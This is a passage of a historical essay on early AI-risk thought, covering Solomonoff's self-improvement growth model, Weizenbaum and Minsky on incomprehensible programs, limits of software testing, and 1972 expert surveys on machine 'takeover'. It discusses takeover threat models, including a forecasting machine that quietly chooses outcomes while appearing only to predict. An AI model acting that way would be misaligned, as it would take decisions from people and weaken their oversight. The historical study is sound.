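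In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wrote that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He added that reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour that earns a reward, is liable to produce such judgements.

### Whether understood principles remove the danger

McCarthy's preferred approach would make a machine safer in several ways. Its designers could read and change its goal if they had written it as an explicit statement. They could also separate the part that gives advice from anything that acts. When the machine proposed a plan, they could trace its steps and check whether any involved deceiving its users.

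But people can understand the principles of a program without being able to predict its results, as Samuel's checkers program had already shown. A general planner built on clear logical rules would examine far more possibilities than its designers could, and might find a disastrous plan that none of them had considered. Even a perfectly understood machine can also pursue a badly stated goal, which is the problem Wiener raised.

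The machine might also be asked to improve itself. If it found a better design that its makers could not follow, they would have to reject it or lose the understanding that made the first version safe. McCarthy also could not stop someone else from building a self-improving system first, and Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. AI later developed mainly through trained neural networks, which is much closer to the approach McCarthy warned about, though people still plan and run most of the training.

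The choice of route matters most for McCarthy's claim that policy on human-level AI could wait. He argued that people who understood AI well enough to produce it would know much more about the consequences of different policies, and could ask the machine itself. This is reasonable on his own route, where building the machine requires that understanding, but on the other route people could build it and still know little about it. Asking the machine for a policy is also useful only if the machine meets Good's condition of being docile. McCarthy believed that machines would remain equal to humans for only one generation of computers, so people who waited until then might have only a few years to decide.

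### Solomonoff's calculation

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who studied how machines can generalize from data, tried to calculate how long the change would take. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out milestones that began with the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956. The next was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years. Machines that could usefully improve themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, might follow 5 to 10 years later, and a machine with roughly human ability in several fields a few years after that. The last two milestones were a machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists and one many times more capable.

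Nobody had yet made the self-improvement step work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but he could not get it to devise good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for itself. Solomonoff reported that Lenat was still optimistic.

The calculation starts at the point where machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and $R$ the rate of spending on artificial scientists. If $R$ is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community. Then

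$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

In the first equation, the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff set $A$ at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years, which was roughly the rate at the time. A community twice as large would double $x$ in two years.

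Dividing the second equation by the first gives $x$ in terms of $c$. Putting the result back into the first leaves

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because growth depends on the square of $c$, the community grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a definite time for any positive $R$. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for $R = 1$, 11.11 years for $R = 0.1$ and 21.51 years for $R = 0.01$. (Solving the equation again gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Spending a hundredth as much delays the result by only about 17 years.

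For a realistic case, he guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so hardware equal to ten thousand brains would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would make $R$ equal to 0.1 and put the infinity point in about 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely. His equation implies that most of this growth would come late. With $R = 0.1$, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point and a hundred times about six weeks before. Anyone who followed McCarthy's advice to wait would see little unusual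 for most of the period.

The weakest assumption, in the second equation, is that a constant number of scientists can keep doubling the power of computers every four years forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more effort to sustain steady growth. Solomonoff admitted that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that he had only faith that more would be discovered.

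His result still holds if research gets harder slowly enough as computers improve, so the dispute is about how quickly it gets harder. Suppose the right-hand side of the second equation becomes $A\,c\,/\,x^{\beta}$. The community still reaches infinity in a finite time if $\beta$ is below 1. It grows exponentially if $\beta$ is 1, and more slowly than that if $\beta$ is above 1.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff said that his estimate of hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At the rate of progress he assumed, a factor of 10 would add only about 13 years. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of the machine needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine would share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

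### A toy series

An invented series shows the central issue without the economics. Suppose a machine's ability doubles in the first four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

$$4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 8 \text{ years}$$

All the doublings fit into eight years, however many there are. If every doubling takes four years, the total time has no such limit. If each one takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, progress slows even though the machine is always improving itself.

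| Each later doubling takes | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | just under 8 years | 8 years |
| equally long | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 years | no limit |
| 1.41 times as long | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 | about 300 years | no limit |

Self-improvement occurs in all three rows, so showing that a machine can improve itself does not show that an explosion will follow. But an explosion need not be infinite to be dangerous. If no doubling could take less than a month, perhaps because people had to install new equipment, the first series would still complete ten doublings, which multiply ability by about a thousand, in a little over eight years.

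By 2026, researchers had begun to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would accelerate without more people or computing power if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. They called the calculation rough and did not rule out an acceleration in the near future, because the gain had been rising. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. The pace of progress may therefore not show whether self-amplification has begun.

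### From rapid progress to control

Solomonoff worried more about many inventions coming at once than about machines seizing power. He listed the main advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. People had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

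Solomonoff hoped the machines would help by predicting the results of social action. But a public prediction can change what people do, so several different predictions may each come true if announced. In his example, one prediction might be that many people would be hurt and another that nobody would. He proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or having a human intermediary decide which to publish. Without an intermediary, the machine would be choosing what happens to people while appearing only to forecast it. This resembles Dubarle's machine to govern and is a route to takeover that requires neither force nor a wish for power.

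He also proposed that the machines should explain each new technology in a way people could understand. He wrote that people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain this way. He did not say who would refuse to use a technology that a rival was already using successfully.

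## How people come to depend on programs that nobody understands

In 1972, thirteen years before Solomonoff's warning about unexplained technology, Weizenbaum argued in *Science* that governments and armies were already relying on programs they did not understand and could no longer give up. Most of these programs had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. He mentioned systems used to select targets in Vietnam, war games at the Pentagon, and operating systems, which manage a computer's own work.

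### Patches and advice

Minsky had already described how a program gets into this state, in the 1967 essay where he denied that computers do only what their programmers tell them. He thought that beginners could safely see a program as a sequence of instructions, but that a large program was more like a set of law courts that call on one another for evidence and rulings.

Minsky's example was a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael, which had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". The program had been told that a chain is part of a bicycle, so when someone typed that a power-saw has a chain, it treated the chain as a part. It was then told that John owns a chain. When someone next typed that a cuckoo-clock has a chain, the program responded by requesting a clearer sentence, because its stored facts now included chains both as parts and as possessions. Raphael had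 written simple rules, but the result in each case depended on everything the program had been told before. When a program contains many such decision procedures, Minsky wrote, the programmer has only a sketchy idea of when each will be called upon.

Patches make programs harder to understand. Warren Teitelman, at MIT, built PILOT, a system that let a programmer add "advice" to a program that was already running. He used it on the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals eat the missionaries wherever the missionaries are outnumbered. His first program let the missionaries get eaten. Teitelman then typed a statement that made the part of the program that measured progress reject certain uneven groupings. Someone could add this advice while knowing very little about how that part worked or where it was in the program.

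This is convenient, but an earlier piece of advice might stop the program from using the progress measure in some situations, and then someone would still get eaten. A newcomer who found the fault could study the whole program and repair it properly, or guess at the cause and add more advice. Guessing is quicker, but each added piece of advice gives the next person more to study.

Minsky wrote that a programmer who works like this starts "to hope instead of know". He said this had already happened with some big programs, and he expected it to become much more common with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer from separate consoles. Each programmer would test the program on different examples and insert advice independently. The program might improve without any of them understanding all of it, or it might get worse and they might be unable to fix it. By then the program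 would not be carrying out any single programmer's instructions.

### From the program to the institution

Minsky was defending ambitious programming, and he treated the loss of understanding as a consequence of it. In 1972 Weizenbaum described a similar process in large organisations, without citing Minsky, and followed it further, to the point where the organisations could not work without their programs.

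He did not object to complicated programs whose knowledge came from explicit theories, such as DENDRAL and Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Unless the program had an error, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's answers was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and could argue about it. But the programs that managers, officials and generals used often rested on no such theory. Programmers had strung techniques together until the result worked. They also borrowed methods from theory-based programs such as DENDRAL, which made their programs perform better but no easier to understand.

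Teams often spent years building these systems, and most of the original programmers had left by the time one came into use. The organisation therefore stopped understanding the program just as it began to rely on it. Nobody could say explicitly what rules the program applied, and any substantial change to them would probably stop the whole system from working. Weizenbaum thought many systems had already reached this stage. Nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, he wrote, but too many people depended on them for anyone to remove them.

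Weizenbaum turned last to responsibility, arguing that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while believing that they still framed the questions and answered them. His father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such author. If an official cannot explain a result and the people who wrote the program have gone, nobody is left to answer for it. *The Limits of Computation* treats this passage as an early account of how hard it is to contest a computer's decision.

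Weizenbaum also feared that, over generations, a system that nobody could modify or abandon would permanently fix what counted as a fact. People filter knowledge as they pass it on, because each generation has to learn it again, but such a system can only grow. This is the most speculative part of the article.

The earlier steps are plausible, but an organisation can interrupt them. It can keep good records, or run a new system beside the old one until it trusts the new one. Weizenbaum also overstated how fixed such systems are. IBM extensively rewrote OS/360, the large operating system it had announced in 1964, and replaced it with a series of successors, though these can still run many programs from the 1960s. IBM could change the inside of the system much more easily than it could drop the features its customers relied on.

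His evidence was also thin, partly because the military systems were secret. He documented one accident, on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once. He did not say that the program was too complicated for its operators to understand, so the accident shows how much damage an error can do but little about opacity.

Michie included the article among the papers for the Villa Serbelloni meeting, and many of the participants became outspoken critics of Weizenbaum four years later (Powell, 2023, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*).

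### The chapter on incomprehensible programs

They were criticizing Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which quotes Minsky's passage about patches at length in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". The passage was useful to Weizenbaum because Minsky was a leader of AI research and was not trying to alarm anyone. Weizenbaum accepted Minsky's description but drew a much darker conclusion. He wrote that composing such a program was more like creating a bureaucracy than like building a machine.

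The chapter also describes the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Officials had the Pentagon's computers change reports of raids on Cambodia into reports of raids on South Vietnam, and senior people who read the results believed them. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that they had become "slaves to these damned computers".

This case illustrates misplaced trust well, and also how a commander blamed a machine for what people had done, but it is a poor example of an incomprehensible program because whoever arranged the falsification knew what the program was doing. The program was opaque only to people who saw just its output, as was Turing's program at Manchester.

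### What the critics answered

Most of the reviewers argued with Weizenbaum's moral views. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, said the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Buchanan had helped write DENDRAL, one of the programs Weizenbaum had cited as well founded. Lederberg, in his own *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". He had written the review for the *New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it.

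McCarthy was the harshest critic of Weizenbaum's book. His draft review identified five main points in it, and Weizenbaum (1976) answered them one by one in *A Response to John McCarthy*. The points concerned the limits of computer reasoning, tasks that computers should not do, the harm science had done to people's view of life, other sources of knowledge, and the wickedness of certain people and institutions. None of the five was about incomprehensible programs, and Weizenbaum did not object to the omission. He said that his main point, if there was only one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it. Much of the dispute was about whether a computer should practise psychotherapy if it could cure people.

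McCarthy came closer to the mechanism in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He wrote that if the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers, he would criticise the assumptions and not rationality itself. He added that the mistake might be in the data or, worse, built into the program. This fairly answers someone who blames reason for bad policy, but it requires a critic who can find the wrong assumption, and Weizenbaum had denied that anyone could do this reliably in a large, patched-together program. None of the five questions McCarthy then proposed for a public debate dealt with this problem.

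Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory wrote a calmer assessment, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), after a seminar with Weizenbaum. He thought harsh accusations had obscured the book's important concerns. He recast one moral objection as a technical one, arguing that a computer would make a bad judge or psychiatrist because it would share too little culture with the people it judged or treated.

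Kuipers thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve the problems of intelligence without a deep theory, so he did not expect programmers to patch together an intelligent program without anyone learning from it. If he was right, that was reassuring about AI, but not about operating systems, which had become indispensable without being intelligent. Later neural networks are evidence against his view, because researchers have trained networks that can hold a conversation and write programs, although nobody has a full theory of how they do it.

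He also insisted that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, at least until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. Weizenbaum would likely have agreed, since he was complaining that organisations did not behave this way. An organisation could follow the rule by putting a named person in charge of each program, with the authority to stop it. But if that person cannot understand the program or do without it, the rule only determines who is blamed.

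Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that much of the apparent complexity of a program, or of a person, comes from its environment. Weizenbaum attacked him for this in 1972, arguing that the claim was obviously true of programs but did not make people simple. It does not make programs easy to understand either. A tax program may be complicated only because tax law is, but anyone checking it must still understand both the program and the law.

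Simon gave a better answer in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), arguing that complex systems are often "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts inside each component affect one another strongly while the components affect one another only weakly. A person can then study one component in detail and treat the rest in outline. On this view, large programs need not be opaque, and those that are have been put together badly. This objection challenges the central part of Weizenbaum's mechanism, but it depends on the components staying separate. Advice like Teitelman's can undo the separation, because anyone can insert it into the middle of a component without knowing what else it will affect.

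Simon's later article "What Computers Mean for Man and Society", published in *Science* in 1977, dealt more with how people see themselves. He compared humanity losing its unique claim to thought with losing its place at the centre of the universe, and thought people could keep their dignity without being unique. This answers Weizenbaum's fear that computers would degrade people's self-image, but doesn't address whether an army can understand its target selection system.

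### What testing can settle

An organisation might not need to understand a program if it could test the program thoroughly. Suppose a small program contains 40 points at which it takes one of two branches, and that each choice is independent of the others. The number of possible paths is

$$2^{40} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

At one test per millisecond, trying every path takes about 1.1 billion seconds, or 35 years. A computer that ran a million tests a second would finish in less than 13 days, but with another 20 branches it would need more than 36,000 years. In real programs, many branches depend on one another, which reduces the number of paths, but loops can increase it enormously.

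Nobody tests this way, and for many faults nobody needs to. Suppose a fault appears only when certain branches all go a particular way, and that each test chooses every branch at random. The average wait before a test hits the fault is then:

| Branches that must go a particular way | Chance that one test hits the fault | Average wait at one test per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 8 milliseconds |
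| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1 in about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

Carefully chosen tests do better than random ones. Nine are enough to try every pair of the 40 branches in all four combinations. Testing is therefore good at finding faults with simple causes but bad at finding those that require many conditions to occur together, as they may in an unusual emergency.

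These figures also hold only if something can tell a right answer from a wrong one within a millisecond. If a person has to spend a minute judging each result, a thousand tests take about two working days and the full set takes two million years. For a patchwork with no theory behind it, there may be no agreed right answer to check against.

Simon's separate components greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the 40 branches fall into four components of ten, and nothing in one affects the others, a tester can check each component by itself. That takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tests, which the same computer would finish in about four seconds. But if the tester overlooks even one piece of data that the components share, those tests may miss a fault that appears only when the components run together.

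### Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, was well known for his work on dividing programs into separate modules. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He resigned that June and explained why in eight short essays, published as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

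Parnas compared software with other engineering products. If an amplifier works at 10 volts and at 20, it will probably work at 15, because a small change in input usually makes a small change in output. An engineer can therefore learn a great deal from a few tests. The same can't be assumed of a program, because changing a single digit may send it down a different branch. Computer hardware also has a huge number of possible states, but it consists largely of copies of a few simple circuits, which engineers can test separately. Software has much less repetition.

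Missile defence added its own difficulties. The software would have to pick out warheads whose behaviour nobody could know for certain before the battle, while the enemy was destroying some of the computers and sensors it depended on. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and Parnas pointed out that military aircraft software still showed faults in combat even after test flights in near-battle conditions. The battle would also be too short for programmers to fix mistakes as they ordinarily did with new software.

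He argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the software before the only occasion on which it mattered, not that it was certain to fail. Weizenbaum had described programs whose authors had left, but this argument would also apply to a program whose original team had documented every line and was still working on it.

The Eastport Study Group, a panel that the project's managers had set up under the computer scientist Danny Cohen, replied in December 1985. It agreed that the existing plans were unsound because they relied on tight central coordination. It proposed that groups of weapons fight largely on their own, so that engineers could test each group and infer how the whole system would behave. The proposal applied Simon's answer to weapons. Parnas objected that the groups would not be independent, because they would have to share information about the same targets and one enemy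 could attack them all at once.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, told the Senate that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software for missile defence. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the American telephone network, a huge distributed system that worked very reliably. But engineers had built the network over decades while customers used it every day, so they had the realistic testing that missile defence would lack.

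A failure of the telephone network later provided some evidence for Parnas's view. On 15 January 1990, a fault in new software caused failures to spread through the AT&T long-distance system. When a switch recovered from a problem, its messages could make neighbouring switches fail, and those switches then did the same to their own neighbours. About half the calls failed over some nine hours. All the switches ran the same program, so their physical separation gave little protection. However, engineers restored the service that same day, and the network went back to being very reliable. A missile attack would be over in less than an hour, which would leave too little time for such a repair. The United States never built the full defence system, so nobody found out how its software would have performed.

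### Code written by machines

Weizenbaum assumed that people wrote the patches and understood at least their own when they wrote them. By 2026 this was often no longer true. In June of that year, the AI company Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the shared version of a program) in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

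The figure is the company's own, and it measures who wrote the code, not how well anyone understood it. An engineer may study a machine's patch closely or approve it because the tests pass. But if the engineers still wrote as much code themselves as before, a machine share of 80% would make the total five times as large. The same number of reviewers would then have about a fifth as much time for each line. Machines can do some of the reviewing, and they can write tests much faster than people. They might also clear up old patchworks that no programmer has had time to study. Someone must still decide whether the tests check the right things, and if no person has read a patch, perhaps nobody ever knew why it was there.

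## What experts said when asked in 1972 and 1973

The writings of Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum do not show how many of their colleagues shared their worries. Donald Michie tried to find out in 1972 by giving a short questionnaire about the future of machine intelligence to the people who met at the Villa Serbelloni in June. The same questions then went to a larger group, whose answers he published in *Nature*.

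### The poll of 67 computer scientists

The larger group consisted of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie did not explain how they were chosen or how many others had declined to answer. He probably ran the poll himself, because Powell found his questionnaire for the meeting in the Rockefeller Foundation's archive and identifies it as the same survey. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies forecasts of AI, describes his role as unclear.

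In four of the questions, respondents estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed adult human intelligence, before the research had significant industrial spin-off, before it contributed to the study of the brain, and before brain studies contributed to the research. They were also asked whether success would enhance people's intellectual and cultural life or cause it to atrophy, and most expected success to enhance it. Another question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines.

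About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie gave no counts for these answers and did not say how many people skipped the question. About 33 people thought the risk was more than negligible if all 67 answered, but only about 20, fewer than a third of those polled, if just 40 did.

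Even 20 would be a striking number. Ten years earlier, Samuel had assured social scientists that AI was no threat to man, and the people who disagreed with him in this poll worked in or near the field and understood what a program was.

But the answers are hard to interpret. "Takeover" covers both a violent seizure of power and Good's picture of people routinely following advice they cannot assess. "Ultimate" sets no date. The three options also leave a large gap between "negligible" and "substantial", so it is unclear which one someone who put the chance at one in twenty would have chosen.

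People could also have had different reasons for choosing "negligible". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Samuel thought machines were safe because they had no will of their own. Faster progress would give someone who agreed with Shannon a reason to worry, but not someone who agreed with Samuel.

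None of the questions Michie and Powell describe was about dependence on systems that nobody understands. The question about atrophy came closest, but a person can become more capable and more dependent at the same time. A chemist using DENDRAL might identify far more compounds while gradually losing the ability to notice the program's errors.

### How soon they expected human-level machines

More detail survives about the dates. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed a table that appears to come from Michie's poll. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, used it to give these shares:

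| Years until a computing system with adult human intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. The middle respondent falls in the second group. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts this as an answer of 50 years, because the form seems to have offered only five options. She points out that someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. She also gives the number of respondents as 63, so perhaps four people left this question blank.

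In 2022, 50 years after 1972, no system was generally recognized as the equal of an adult human. The 27% of respondents who expected such a system by 1992 were wrong. But they did not say how confident they were, so an answer of 20 years might have been a firm prediction or a guess.

These answers were much more cautious than the famous predictions of the period. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he strongly denied having said it. Good had by then moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. The October 1972 issue of the SIGART Newsletter, published by the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, carried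 Good's prediction that once a chess program could defeat the world champion, an ultraintelligent machine would be at most five years away. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and nobody had built such a machine by 2002.

Grace suggests that public statements tend to be more optimistic than the views of researchers in general. She compared the poll with a collection of recorded predictions, which contained only eleven other predictions made before 1980. The poll therefore represents many more people than all the well-known quotations combined, although nobody knows how representative its respondents were.

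The two sets of answers can also be combined. Suppose that everyone answered both questions, that half thought the takeover risk was more than negligible, and that 73% expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. The share who held both opinions must then be at least

$$50\% + 73\% - 100\% = 23\%$$

So if the assumption is right, nearly a quarter of the group, or more, took the danger seriously even though they thought intelligent machines were decades away.

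### The Delphi study

Firschein and Fischler, who worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, also carried out a forecasting study with Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute. Coles edited the SIGART Newsletter and had announced the project there in October 1972. Local branches of three societies would cooperate on it: his own AI group, the World Future Society, and the systems and cybernetics society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The study was meant to estimate how likely particular technical achievements were and how each would affect society.

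They used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had invented for long-range forecasting. The organisers send the same questions to each expert separately, then send back the median and spread of the answers, without names. The experts can then change their answers, and those far from the median may have to give their reasons. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without embarrassment.

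Suppose five experts estimate when a factory will have a robot that can assemble a pump from loose parts. Their first answers are 1976, 1980, 1985, 1995 and 2020. After seeing the summary, they answer 1980, 1983, 1985, 1990 and 2000. The median is still 1985, but the spread has fallen from 44 years to 20. The expert who said 2020 may have changed his answer because someone explained a technique he had not heard of, in which case the group has learned something. But if he just disliked being the odd one out, the narrower spread makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

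Firschein and colleagues divided AI into areas and imagined products that might come out of each. They asked experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also asked whether its applications and consequences were possible, and whether they were desirable. These questions are more useful than a single one about human-level intelligence, because people can check a predicted date for a particular product, and because an expert can say that something will probably happen but is undesirable.

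However, the experts' opinions on the two matters do not deserve the same weight. A specialist in speech recognition knows more than most people about when a machine will be able to transcribe telephone calls, but has no special knowledge of whether the police should have one. The choice of experts can also bias a Delphi study, because people tend to nominate experts who agree with them.

Powell quotes the paper as reporting a "strong mood of optimism". The paper also described machines as still remote from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. These statements are compatible, since researchers could expect useful products within a few years but no human-level machine during their careers. Later collections of forecasts have sometimes listed a survey by Firschein and Coles on when machines would reach human level, but Grace found that this was apparently Michie's poll, accidentally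 counted twice.

Firschein and colleagues presented their study in August 1973 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which devoted three sessions to funding, applications and social impact. The October issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1973) included notes by the computer scientist Rob Kling on the social impacts of AI. Michie made the study the only preliminary reading for the social part of a course he proposed at Edinburgh.

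### Comparison with later surveys

Muehlhauser knew of no similar survey of experts between 1972 and 2005. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists several later ones, some of which are in the table below. The last row covers a much larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Year | Respondents | Number | Middle estimate for human-level AI | Years ahead |
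|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | William Bainbridge's survey | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| 2009 | People at a conference on general AI | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | People at a conference on the impacts of general AI | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The researchers of 1972 expected human-level AI to take longer than respondents in most later surveys did, even though they had seen far fewer years of disappointing progress. Part of the difference may come from who answered. AI Impacts warns that several of the later groups probably overrepresented people who were especially optimistic about human-level AI. People who attend a conference on general AI are more likely than other computer scientists to think it is coming.

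The surveys also differed in what they asked. The 1972 respondents gave a single number of years until a system would have adult human intelligence. Those in 2023 gave probabilities for different years that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and AI Impacts combined these to find the year with a 50% chance. Other respondents considered the same question for every *occupation*, and their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Since the wording made such a large difference, it is unwise to read much into the 26 years between the first and last rows of the table.

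The answers on risk are even harder to compare. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. One person could not consistently give both answers, because the first outcome includes the second. But different people answered the two versions, and the mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

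There is no fixed way to convert these percentages into Michie's terms. If "substantial" meant 5% or more, at least half the 2023 respondents to the first version would have chosen it or "overwhelming", much as in 1972. If it meant 25% or more, at least half would have chosen "negligible". The surveys also covered different outcomes. A world in which people contentedly let machines govern them might count as a takeover in Michie's poll, but it would not be extinction. A terrorist who killed everyone with a disease designed by AI would cause extinction without any machine taking over. On both occasions, at least a large minority of the specialists who answered took the risk seriously, but the surveys cannot show whether that share had grown or shrunk.

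### The road to the Villa Serbelloni

The meeting at which Michie first used his questionnaire took almost two years to arrange. From August 1970 he was in touch with the Rockefeller Foundation, which ran a conference centre at the villa on Lake Como. His first title for the meeting was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". In April 1971 he planned to discuss "some very startling social repercussions", and he mentioned unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By the time the meeting took place, its title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which no longer mentioned the researchers' responsibility.

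Michie had not yet written anything substantial on the subject, so he sent the foundation "Social implications of intelligent machines", a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found Michie's department in Edinburgh and had since moved to Bristol. Gregory began by arguing that there was no agreed definition of intelligence, and that the effects of intelligent machines would depend heavily on what sort of intelligence they had. He thought machines would do less harm if their intelligence differed substantially from people's.

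Gregory then looked at earlier inventions and concluded that important effects could come from things nobody had noticed. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which he said led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where the residents became ill. Someone who studied only the bus itself, perhaps by counting accidents and passengers, would never have discovered this. The example is a good argument for studying the history of technology, but it also suggests that a panel of experts is likely to miss the most important consequences of their own work.

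In the third part of the paper, on ethics, Gregory imagined a machine acting as a judge. He argued that people could not decide whether this was acceptable by measuring the results, because the question was moral, and he thought the most important questions were about responsibility. A machine might sentence prisoners more consistently than human judges, but nobody would have decided to punish them. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer whom the foundation consulted, said that a conference of the same standard certainly deserved support.

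Gregory did not go to the meeting in Italy. Powell argues that Gregory's idea of the problem had little influence there, because Michie asked for quantities in his questionnaire and nobody invited a philosopher.

### Ten participants and one layman

Five of the ten official participants came from universities: Cordell Green and John McCarthy from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University in New York State, and Michie himself. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for most American AI research.

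The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor" because he took a personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who directed the villa, wrote that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

A psychologist, Jean Hayes Michie of the University of Strathclyde, was at the villa. She was married to Michie, who insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference. Olson reluctantly accepted this but then counted her among the wives. Green's written outline of the discussions does not mention her, so her contribution is unknown.

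Powell found from the foundation's papers that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, although the historian Margaret Boden has written that he refused to join the others because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell mistakenly places him at MIT. In October 1972 the SIGART Newsletter described him as belonging to the Stanford AI project.

Participants received two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. They had to choose times between five and fifty years for human-level intelligence and for industrial spin-off, and to give their opinions on atrophy and takeover. This was a little like a two-round Delphi study, except that the experts talked face to face between rounds. Comparing the two sets of answers could have shown whether five days of discussion changed anyone's mind, but neither Michie nor Powell reports them.

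### Green's list and the dependent city

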